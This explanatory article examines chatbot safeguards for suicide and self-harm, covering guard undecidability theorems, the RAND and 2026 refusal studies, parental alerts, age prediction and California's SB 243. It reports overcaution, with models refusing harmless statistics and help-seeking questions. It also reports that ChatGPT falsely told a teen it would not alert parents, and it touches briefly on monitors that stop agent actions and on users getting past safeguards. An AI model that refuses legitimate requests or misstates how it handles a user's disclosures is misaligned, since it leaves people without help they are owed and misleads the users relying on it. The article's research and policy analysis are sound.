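Such a message could contain instructions for the reader to run a long calculation and do something harmful only if it finishes. To decide whether the message is dangerous, the guard would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, which is Turing's halting problem. So the policy is undecidable, and no guard can enforce it perfectly on a model that can produce every text.

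### What the proofs leave open

That last theorem doesn't apply to real chatbots, because their replies have a maximum length. This means there are only finitely many possible replies, and every finite set is decidable. In principle, a table listing the correct verdict for each possible reply would be a perfect guard.

The table would be too large to write out, because even with just 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1431 different texts of 1,000 characters. Amer and colleagues also show that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a maximum length and produce the matching guard. But neither these two points nor the theorem establishes whether a compact and accurate guard is possible for a particular chatbot.

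The imagined reader, who can carry out any program without error for as long as it takes, is also not much like a person. People misread things, get tired, argue and change their minds. The researchers state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion. Predicting how someone will respond to a message is extremely hard, but for reasons that have little to do with Turing's question.

Even the table of verdicts would not solve the problem of the novelist and the person in danger. A policy in this framework is a fixed set of texts, so it either forbids or permits a given reply for everyone. If the same reply is right for one of them and wrong for the other, a guard that enforces the policy perfectly can still produce the wrong result for one of them.

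None of the three sets of theorems gives a minimum error rate for ordinary use. Wolf and colleagues prove that certain prompts exist, without estimating how often people write them. Ball and colleagues prove their result for constructed models. Amer and colleagues count texts without weighting them by how often they occur, and a guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts that hardly ever occur.

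Amer and colleagues show how large the gap between those counts and ordinary use can be. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite collection of replies covers all but one in a million of the model's replies. A guard could pass the permitted replies in that collection and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden reply and would wrongly block a permitted one less than once in a million times. Such a guard exists for every policy, including the undecidable ones, but there is no general method for building it.

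By the simplest argument, a chatbot that can only answer or redirect will give the wrong reply to at least 20 of the 1,000 people with the same transcript, whatever rule it follows. To turn that into a failure rate for ChatGPT, researchers would need to know how often people at risk write the same things as people who are not at risk, and for which requests. They can't derive that number from a theorem. They also can't find it by reading transcripts alone, because they would need to know who was in danger.

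The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee of perfection, but guardrails can still be useful. Training a model hard or adding a filter doesn't let a company promise that no conversation will ever get past its safeguards. But the proofs don't justify leaving those safeguards as they are, or treating any particular failure as unavoidable. If the Raine family's account is correct, OpenAI's classifier flagged the danger hundreds of times, and the company could have responded despite the limits the theorems describe.

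### Judging text and stopping actions

Amer and colleagues find that more can be guaranteed when a safeguard can watch what happens and step in. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that might delete a company's files. A guard that reads the code would have to predict what the program will do, and no guard can do that correctly for every program. A monitor that watches the program run can instead wait until the program tries to delete a file and stop it then.

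Unlike the guard, the monitor can be perfect, but it needs a definite list of forbidden actions, a view of every action the program takes, and the power to stop each one before it happens. Under those conditions, it prevents every forbidden action and never interrupts a program that wouldn't have taken one.

This is useful for AI agents, which can change files or send emails, but much less useful for an ordinary conversation about self-harm, where the chatbot's only action is to deliver text. The monitor has to judge the text to decide whether to block it, which brings back the original problem. It also can't observe what the person does afterwards, because that happens outside the system.

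### Writing the rule as an error rate

Amer and colleagues argue that if no safeguard can enforce a rule perfectly, the people who write the rule should plan for the safeguard's mistakes. They propose replacing "the system must never do this" with a rule that states which errors are tolerable, how often, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. The rule should also name who reviews the cases that go wrong.

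For self-harm, a rule of this kind would need at least two limits, one on missed cases and one on false alarms, because a chatbot could meet the first by redirecting everyone who mentioned sadness and the second by redirecting nobody. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking more is not automatically safer, since a block can also withhold a warning or a remedy. For example, a chatbot that redirects a parent who asks how to talk to a suicidal child withholds advice the parent needs.

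The limit on missed cases should be a share of the conversations that involve risk, not of all conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 involves risk, a chatbot that never redirected anyone would miss every one of those cases, but they would make up only 0.1% of all conversations.

To be 95% confident that a chatbot misses fewer than 5% of conversations that involve risk, reviewers would need a random sample of about 60 such conversations with no misses. If one conversation in 1,000 involves risk, they would have to read about 60,000 conversations to find that many, three times as many as the Ash audit covered. The measured rate would still include only the cases a careful reader could recognise.

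Failures caused by people who deliberately try to get past the safeguard need a separate limit. Suppose one user in 1,000 tries and succeeds one time in ten. The chatbot will give a harmful reply in at least one conversation in 10,000, however accurate it is with everybody else. An average over ordinary users could exclude these failures entirely, and improving that average might not reduce them.

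A regulator or company may be reluctant to publish how many missed cases it will tolerate, because each one could be a person who dies. But a rule that forbids any misses doesn't bring the number to zero. It also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that misses one person in 100 from one that misses half of them, since both have broken the rule.

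## The 30-question study and the cost of refusing too much

The simplest way to miss fewer people at risk is to redirect every conversation in which suicide comes up. A chatbot that did this would not have to judge who was writing or why, so a false claim to be a novelist would make no difference.

The rule would also redirect many people who need an answer. A widow may want to understand her husband's death, and a father may need to know what to say to his daughter tonight. Researchers need statistics, and a writer may want help with a character's grief. Some people have had suicidal thoughts for years and want to talk about them without setting off an emergency response each time. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023.

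### How clinicians and chatbots judged the questions

In August 2025 Ryan McBain of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and colleagues published a study of how chatbots handle questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions about statistics and policy, suicide attempts, and help for people with suicidal thoughts. Thirteen clinicians then graded each question from very low to very high risk (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). They were grading the risk that someone would use the answer to enable a suicide (Psychiatric News, 2025, *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*). A question from a person in distress could therefore get a lower grade than a detached question about methods.

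The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times in October 2024. They counted a reply as direct if it answered the question with specific information, and as indirect if it deflected, generalised or refused.

None of the three chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk questions, while Gemini answered only 25% of them. The problem was with questions between these extremes. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

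ChatGPT answered low-risk questions 73% of the time, slightly less often than high-risk ones. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* quotes the researchers as saying that ChatGPT was "averse" to answering questions about getting help, such as a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet it often answered questions about how lethal different methods are. Making ChatGPT more cautious about the whole subject could have reduced its answers about lethality, but only by making it refuse more questions about getting help.

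When the chatbots declined to answer, they usually encouraged the user to contact a friend, a professional or a hotline. ChatGPT consistently gave an old hotline number instead of 988.

Other researchers have also found errors in both directions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, describes a study in which chatbots assessed the suicide risk of military veterans. Compared with clinicians, the chatbots underrated the risk in the most acute cases and overrated it in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran.

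### The same questions in 2026

Stamatis and colleagues put the 30 questions to Ash, the mental-health chatbot, and to six newer general-purpose models, 100 times each. These are the shares of direct answers at each grade of risk:

| Model | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 89% | 62% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 93% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 66% | 56% | 0.2% |
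| DeepSeek V3 | 36% | 55% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 65% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 63% | 69% | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| Ash | 5% | 27% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 answered questions at the highest grade directly 14% of the time, almost entirely because of one question, which it answered directly 81 times out of 100. At the high grade, the models' direct-answer rates ranged from 0% to 79%, so they had not converged on a common standard since 2024.

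The models that almost never answered high-risk questions also withheld a lot of harmless information. DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 gave direct answers to only 36% to 63% of the very-low-risk questions, which are about statistics and policy. These three models and Ash answered low-risk questions more often than very-low-risk ones, possibly because all four very-low-risk questions mention suicide, while one of the five low-risk questions does not. If the models were reacting partly to the word, that one question could raise their answer rate on low-risk questions by as much as 20 points.

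Ash's 5% rate of direct answers may be reasonable for an app that people open when they want support, since the app can ask what prompted the question, but it would be useless to a researcher. Stamatis and colleagues caution that directness alone does not measure safety, and that a low rate could reflect either good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

RAND researchers and others repeated the study in March 2026. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in their consumer versions and through the API. At the highest grade, 4.6% of replies in the consumer versions were direct, compared with 24.8% through the API. At the high grade, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Some of the caution users see therefore comes from the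 finished product rather than the model.

The two 2026 studies disagree about Gemini 3 Flash. Stamatis and colleagues recorded no direct answers to high-risk questions, while Cantor and colleagues, testing a preview version through the API, recorded about 65%. The model may have changed between the tests, or the two automated judges may have classified direct and indirect answers differently. Basing a rule on one study's percentages would be unwise.

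A direct answer can also include a redirect. In the consumer versions, 74% of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions mentioned crisis resources or professional help. A chatbot can therefore refer someone to help and keep talking, although the referral does not make a dangerous answer safe.

The consumer chatbots had also become much better at answering harmless questions. They answered 99.4% of the questions about statistics and policy, and all five always answered users who were worried about a suicidal friend.

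Grok was the exception on the two questions that ask for advice for someone having suicidal thoughts. Its consumer version gave no direct answer in any of its 200 replies, while the same model answered directly all 200 times through the API. Advice to call a crisis line counted as a direct answer, so Grok was not marked down for redirecting people. In a typical indirect reply, a chatbot apologised, said it could not help with such requests and named an organisation to contact.

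Grok probably refused because something in the product reacted to the subject, which is how the wider rule would work. Clinicians had graded both questions as medium risk, so a rule that refused everything from medium upwards would also have refused them. Cantor and colleagues point out that refusing to engage may itself cause harm if the person gets no resources.

### Talking about suicide and giving information about methods

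The wider rule would make more sense if talking about suicide made people more likely to attempt it. Many professionals worry that it does. Several of the cancer-care staff interviewed for *Practitioners' perspective* feared that asking a patient about suicide might give the patient the idea.

*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (2026) cites meta-analyses and reviews in which asking people about suicide did not appear to cause suicidal thoughts. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. It also describes a small study in which 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said that talking about suicide had not distressed them.

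This evidence comes from conversations with clinicians and researchers, who can notice a bad reaction and respond, so it doesn't establish that talking with a chatbot is equally safe. It also concerns talk about a person's thoughts and feelings, and doesn't support giving out information about methods. The World Health Organization advises against describing methods in detail and recommends referring people to crisis resources.

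A chatbot could follow both pieces of advice by withholding that information and continuing to talk. A rule triggered by the subject of suicide would also stop the conversation, although the evidence gives no reason to think the subject itself is dangerous.

Cantor and colleagues put suicide deaths in the United States at about 49,000 in 2023. For every person who died, roughly 260 adults seriously considered suicide. A chatbot should take all of them seriously, but most are not about to die, and many could benefit from an ordinary conversation about how they feel.

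### What people do with a hotline message

A redirect helps most if the person contacts the service it names. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. About a third had turned to a chatbot because no professional or friend was available at the time, and another third because they feared that other people would judge them. Redirecting the second group to a helpline means asking them to talk to a stranger, which is what they were trying to avoid.

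*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the people in that survey described using a crisis line after a chatbot referred them, and that some found the referral distressing. Zuromski and her co-authors work for Crisis Text Line, which provides counselling by text message, so they have no obvious motive to play down the value of referrals. They conclude that chatbots should at least offer crisis resources, but that a phone number is not enough.

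The survey can't establish how often redirects fail. Its respondents had chosen to use a chatbot, mostly liked the experience and were willing to write about it. Someone who saw a hotline number, called it and never returned to the chatbot would be unlikely to take part. Only four respondents said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Earlier research indicates that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call, so the difficulty is getting people to call.

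In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and the users 3.64. Both are near the midpoint, and the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the long-term effects somewhat better than the short-term ones (4.07 versus 3.49), so a refusal that feels bad at the time may still do some good.

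Those ratings may be too pessimistic, because the researchers took their examples from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences. Only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused while seeking support.

The strongest claim about harm has the least evidence. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a sudden scripted refusal from a chatbot that had seemed warm and attentive can feel like abandonment and discourage the person from seeking help again. They draw on research about attachment and about therapists who end treatment without warning. Their direct evidence is a handful of reports, including an anonymous social media post by a user distressed by a safety warning. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured how common it is or whether it leads to self-harm.

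Ni and Yang propose a gentler redirect. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge what the person is feeling, make clear that these limits are not the person's fault, and offer at least two safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. Tang and colleagues found that users and professionals also wanted chatbots to explain their limits early.

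Much of this would be easy to try. But one of the sample replies invites the user to come back and continue the work with the chatbot, which could strengthen the reliance on chatbots that suicide prevention training is meant to avoid.

### Counting the false alarms

The Ash audit can be used to estimate how many people a detector would redirect by mistake. In the audit's random sample of 600 conversations, the language model that searched for risk flagged all six with real risk and five of the other 594. At those rates, the model would flag all 10,000 conversations with real risk in a million, along with about 8,300 without it, so slightly more than half of its flags would be correct.

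Six cases are far too few to make these numbers reliable. At 95% confidence, the number of conversations with real risk could be from about 3,700 to 22,000 per million. The detector's true success rate could be as low as 54%, in which case it would miss about 4,600 of the 10,000. The false alarm estimate is no more reliable because it is based on only five conversations, and the true number could be from about 3,000 to 19,000.

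Risk is probably also rarer in a general-purpose chatbot than in Ash. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% refers to weekly users, not conversations. If the same share of conversations involved real risk, the same detector would find 1,500 cases per million conversations and raise about 8,400 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

That is still fewer than six false alarms for each true case. If a flag only displays a banner with a crisis number, many people would accept that rate. If it ends the conversation, 8,400 wrongly flagged people in every million conversations don't get what they came for, and the 1,500 people at risk lose the conversation too. The harm from flagging broadly therefore depends at least as much on what the redirect does as on how often it is wrong.

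The audit also gives some idea of what flagging more conversations would achieve. In September's 10,000 conversations, the detector flagged 258 in at least three of its four checks and another 318 in only one or two. Including those 318 more than doubled the number of flags, but the audit found no one among them who was at risk and hadn't received crisis resources.

On that evidence, the extra flags did not help Ash's users, although the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1% among them. Ash's model had already offered help in nearly all the conversations its classifier missed, but a chatbot with weaker training might not, so extra flags could matter more for its users.

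### How firm a refusal should be

McBain told the Associated Press, in a report published by The Standard, that "we need some guardrails". He also told 404 Media that companies should test their chatbots against clinicians' judgements at every level of risk, publish the results and direct people in crisis to services such as 988. He doubts that companies will do enough if they regulate themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Raine family want firmer refusals, and both blame OpenAI for moving away from them.

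A good argument on their side is that a comforting conversation may not be helpful. Zuromski and colleagues warn that a chatbot's empathy may persuade young people that they are already getting enough help, so that they put off telling a parent or a professional. If that happens often, interrupting a pleasant conversation with a redirect could do more good than letting it continue. Users' own reports can't settle this, because someone who is slowly getting worse may still be grateful for the company.

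Some evidence, however, suggests that these conversations can lead people towards help. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot's response, and a significant number took a positive step afterwards, such as turning to a friend. The mental health experts they interviewed considered contact with other people essential, but also saw talking to a chatbot as a sign that someone was willing to accept help. A chatbot that ends the exchange then may waste that opportunity. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of students who used an AI companion said it had stopped them from attempting suicide, though nobody can check what they would otherwise have done.

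Hardly anyone wants chatbots to explain methods, or objects to their offering a crisis line. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a chatbot should keep talking after it has withheld the information and made the referral. The limited evidence favours continuing, provided the chatbot keeps trying to connect the person with somebody else, and gives little support to refusing the whole subject. Some questions would stay hard under any rule, because a researcher and a person in danger can ask about lethality in identical words.

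Companies could learn much more than outside researchers can. Zuromski and colleagues note that the companies hold the data on how many users follow a link to a crisis service, and that nobody has published these figures for young people. A company could compare a short scripted redirect with one that also asks what is stopping the person from calling. Outside chatbots, brief programmes that address such obstacles have shown promise in increasing the use of crisis services. If the longer reply led more people to contact a crisis service, there would be a strong case for adopting it.

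## Safeguards that act outside the conversation

A person in crisis still has to act on a chatbot's referral, however well the chatbot words it. Some newer safeguards don't depend on the chatbot getting every reply right. These either alert a parent or a friend, or limit who can use the chatbot or for how long.

A monitor can stop an AI agent's actions, such as a payment or a file deletion, as the agent attempts them. Self-harm is harder to guard against because nobody can take back a chatbot's reply once the person has read it, and any harm comes later, through a decision the system can't detect.

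These are the main measures that OpenAI and Character.AI have tried:

| Measure | Trigger | Who acts | Relies on software noticing risk in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental alert | Software flags a linked teenager's conversation and a reviewer confirms the concern | The parent | Yes |
| Trusted contact | Software flags an adult's conversation and a reviewer confirms the concern | A person the user chose | Yes |
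| Human review | Software flags a conversation | Trained reviewers | Yes |
| Age estimation | Account details, habits and general topics suggest a minor | The system, by applying teenage settings | No |
| Time limits | A long chat, or a schedule set by a parent | The system | No |
| Closing the service to minors | The user's age | The company | No |

If the software doesn't detect someone's distress, nobody reviews the conversation and no alert goes out. Age estimates, time limits and closure don't depend on detecting distress, but they don't show when a person is in danger.

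### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched parental alerts on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager must first agree to link their accounts. When the software detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false, because it thought a false alert was better than silence (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

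The parent receives a brief description of the concern, but not the conversation. OpenAI has since added alerts about disordered eating and about accounts it bans for violence. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

The most detailed outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. Testers opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played four invented teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

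OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The company told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, then added the delay to its help page. Testers had linked some accounts for less time than that and others for more.

The delay weakens the result but doesn't fully account for it. If 13 accounts had been eligible for alerts, getting none would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true alert rate was below about 21%. If only six had been eligible, the rate could have been as high as 39%. Even these upper limits would be poor for disclosures this explicit.

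Common Sense Media did receive four alerts on accounts it tested for weeks. It concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one disclosure is. This may be right, but those accounts had also been linked for longer, so the delay could explain part of the pattern.

Testers sent 990 prompts on the first of these accounts before the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for younger users. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. Testers sent 450 prompts on the second account after the launch, and two alerts arrived, each within an hour of testing on its subject.

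The system sent the parent two alerts over 450 prompts, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, but comparing the two numbers doesn't give a miss rate, because no parent needs 251 alerts.

More seriously, neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no further alerts followed as the disclosures continued. A parent who missed a single email might never have found out. By comparison, Common Sense Media found that with some mental health apps designed for teenagers, a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

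Even a perfect alert can reach only families that have linked their accounts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gave no figures. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

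Suppose, using invented rates, that one in five teenagers at risk has a linked parent, the software flags 80% of those teenagers, and reviewers confirm 90% of the flags. About 14% of teenagers at risk would then have a parent alerted. Software that flagged all of the teenagers with linked parents would raise the figure to only 18%, while doubling the number of linked families would raise it to 29%.

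### A contact the user has chosen

Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation first. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, and OpenAI aims for a decision in under an hour. The message says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in.

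A friend can find out things that a transcript leaves out. They may know about an earlier attempt, hear over the phone that something is wrong, or go to the user's house. If the company warns the user before contacting the friend, the user has a chance to ask for help themselves, which may be easier on both people than a message from a company.

But the user has to set this up in advance, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that doing so may be challenging for someone already in crisis. People with nobody to name can't use it. Others may not want to, since fear of being judged is one reason people turn to a chatbot. OpenAI also doesn't offer the feature in shared workspaces, such as those for businesses and universities.

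OpenAI supports the alert feature by citing expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. This guidance is a good reason to try the feature, but it isn't evidence that an alert from a chatbot company prevents suicide attempts.

### People who read flagged conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's human review covered only threats against other people. The two alert features extended it to self-harm. This addresses the Raine family's most serious allegation, that hundreds of flags on their son's account led to no action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, which a score for a single message does not include.

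Reviewers can correct false alarms, but they never see the messages that the classifier misses. In the earlier example of a million messages, perfect reviewers would dismiss all 9,995 false alarms, but the five risky messages that the classifier missed would still get no response. Real reviewers would also dismiss some of the 495 correct flags by mistake.

Human review would also require a large staff. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15% still holds, 1.5 million of them each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each person's conversations would take 125,000 hours a week, or more than 3,000 full-time reviewers, even without any false alarms.

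OpenAI describes its review team as small, so the team presumably reviews only a fraction of these cases. The company mostly presents self-harm review as the step before an alert, but it has nobody to alert when an adult has no trusted contact. To review everyone, OpenAI would have to hire more reviewers and decide what they should do when a user in danger has no such contact.

### Estimating a user's age

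OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that the model uses how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and their stated age. Adults who have been given the teenage settings can remove them by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company. Since August, ChatGPT has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

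Age prediction can protect a teenager who never mentions distress, but only if it identifies the user as a teenager. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as middle school, locker combinations and summer camp, and said that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but no account moved to the teenage version.

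A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term habits. It is harder to see why a direct statement of age didn't at least prompt a check. The replies could also mislead a parent, who might see ChatGPT mention their child's age and assume the protections were on.

A correct age prediction mostly activates more text-level safeguards, which can fail as others do. Common Sense Media sent the same 201 prompts, which psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis response, before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%.

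OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two tests, so the new settings may not have caused these shifts. It is also unclear whether the replies got worse overall, because many people never call a hotline, and a teenager may be more willing to talk to an aunt or a teacher.

### Limits on time

A parent can set quiet hours, when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs can't use ChatGPT. The block doesn't depend on interpreting what the teenager writes, which removes one source of error, although Common Sense Media found a way around it. The block also applies when the teenager is in distress. Some people turn to a chatbot because no professional or friend is available, and quiet hours could leave a teenager in that position with nobody to talk to.

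Break reminders are milder because the user can ignore them. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT for Teens nearly 2,000 prompts and saw two reminders, about 40% and 60% of the way through chats of more than 150 messages. It saw none when testers spread almost 400 prompts across several chats in three-hour sessions. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than on how long a teenager has been using ChatGPT.

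Most of the drop in safety that Salmani and Lewis measured had happened by the sixth reply, so even the earlier reminder, after roughly 60 messages or more, would have come too late to prevent it. Shorter limits might prevent more failures, but they would interrupt many more harmless conversations. OpenAI did not report any measured effect on self-harm when it announced quiet hours and break reminders.

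### Closing the service to minors

Character.AI tried milder measures before it closed its chats to minors. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for under-18s, with filters on messages and replies, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. It added parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That October, while facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, it announced that from 25 November under-18s could no longer chat with its characters. They could still read their old conversations and make videos and images.

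A ban on minors removes the problem of ambiguous messages for everyone it covers. If a teenager can't use the chatbot, it doesn't matter whether a classifier could detect risk in messages written in a private code or presented as part of a novel. But the company still has to know who is under 18, and the ban does nothing for adults.

A ban also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who used it safely or found it helpful. Some have probably moved to other chatbots, which may have weaker safeguards. No published study seems to have followed them, so it isn't clear whether the ban reduced self-harm. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing its costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, and agreed to sell assets to Disney.

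Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to do something similar by turning off teenagers' access until independent tests show that the safeguards work. The group has supported milder measures too. It advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, which the group's Robbie Torney called "a good starting point".

If OpenAI closed ChatGPT to teenagers, it would give up more than Character.AI did, because many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework. It could allow only homework help, but software would then have to judge from the text where homework ends. Adam Raine also started with schoolwork. A partial closure would therefore miss some of the conversations that a full closure would prevent.

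### Privacy and the police

Alerts and human review mean that a stranger may read what someone wrote in confidence, even if it turns out to be harmless. Measures that don't search for signs of distress reduce privacy in a different way, because the company needs to know who its users are. Persona, the service OpenAI uses to verify age, may ask an adult for a live selfie or a government ID. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. But age prediction can also draw on the general topics a person discusses.

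In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". A month later, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it couldn't reach a parent.

In April 2026 OpenAI said that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. For self-harm, it described providing crisis resources, alerting parents and, in the most serious cases, telling the person to seek emergency help. It did not mention the police in cases of self-harm, so the 2025 decision appears to have still been in force, at least for adults. In later help pages, OpenAI tells parents to call the emergency services themselves.

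One reason to call the police to protect a stranger but not a suicidal user is that the stranger hasn't agreed to any risk, while a suicidal adult would lose their privacy for their own protection. A more practical reason is that the fear of forced hospitalization that keeps some people away from helplines might also stop them confiding in a chatbot that could send the police.

False alarms are another reason for restraint. At the error rates in the earlier illustration, and without human review, 20 of every 21 police visits would be to someone who wasn't in danger. Reviewers would prevent some of these visits, but they would be judging a stranger from a transcript. The case for intervening is also serious, because a person who has decided to die may not respond to a hotline number and may have no trusted contact.

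The case for alerting someone is stronger when the user is a child, but the alert need not always go to a parent. One of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests had an abusive father, and alerting him could have made things worse. A reviewer might notice the abuse if the teenager had mentioned it, but the software could also flag a conversation in which the teenager hadn't.

Teenagers also need to know about the alerts before they decide what to disclose. In one test, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's linked account that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who believed this might reveal more than they meant to, and might not confide in anyone again after the alert arrived. OpenAI could fix this by training ChatGPT to explain, before a teenager says much, that a reviewer may read the conversation and a parent may hear about it.

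## California's chatbot law and the state lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI and Character.AI chose most of these measures themselves and could drop them. A law can require safeguards, but they will still miss some cases, so legislators and courts have to decide what a company owes the people its safeguards miss. California addressed this question in SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026.

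### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* act (2025) applies to AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

ChatGPT very likely qualifies as a companion chatbot under California's law, because many people use it for more than homework or spreadsheets. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) points out that the definition depends on what a system can do. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, also thinks the act may cover chatbots that weren't designed purely for companionship. The duties apply to whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California, so a company that builds an app on OpenAI's model needs its own protocol.

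A video game character is exempt if it sticks to the game and "cannot discuss" mental health or self-harm. A character with a fixed script meets that test easily. If a studio builds the character on a general language model, though, the exemption depends on a guardrail that never fails. A player who talked the character into discussing self-harm would show that it isn't exempt.

### Having a protocol and having one that works

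An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

A company will want to read this as a duty to have a protocol. It would then comply even if its chatbot missed someone at risk, and would break the law only if it had no protocol or its software didn't follow the one it had. The grammar favours this reading, since the protocol is what the operator has to maintain.

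A bereaved family will want to read the law as requiring a successful referral every time, not just an attempt. It requires the referral "if the user expresses" suicidal thoughts and makes no exception for thoughts the software failed to recognise. The same section requires only "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots producing sexual images for minors, so the legislature could have written a weaker duty for referrals too.

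Courts will probably read the act as requiring more than a document, since a page of good intentions would satisfy that, but less than success every time, since every operator would eventually fail. A court could examine whether the protocol works in ordinary use, with audits and benchmarks as evidence. Ash, which missed three cases in 20,000 conversations, would probably pass that test, while a chatbot that answered half of all dangerous requests probably wouldn't.

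The strict reading would cost a large company less than one might expect. Someone injured by a violation can recover the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, plus legal fees. Suppose that 100,000 Californians express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot in a year and it fails to refer 1% of them (both figures are invented). If all 1,000 could prove an injury, the company would owe at least $1 million in damages. Damages for a death would be far higher, and a plaintiff can also ask for an injunction, which might worry the company more than the money.

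On either reading, the act has no penalty for false alarms. An operator could put a hotline number above every conversation, which would do little harm, but a more cautious one might end the conversation whenever suicide came up. One provision seems to encourage this, because operators will have to report the protocols they use to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Taken literally, that wording describes a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all, even with a father worried about his daughter. A rule that set tolerated error rates, as Amer and colleagues propose, could limit both false alarms and missed cases.

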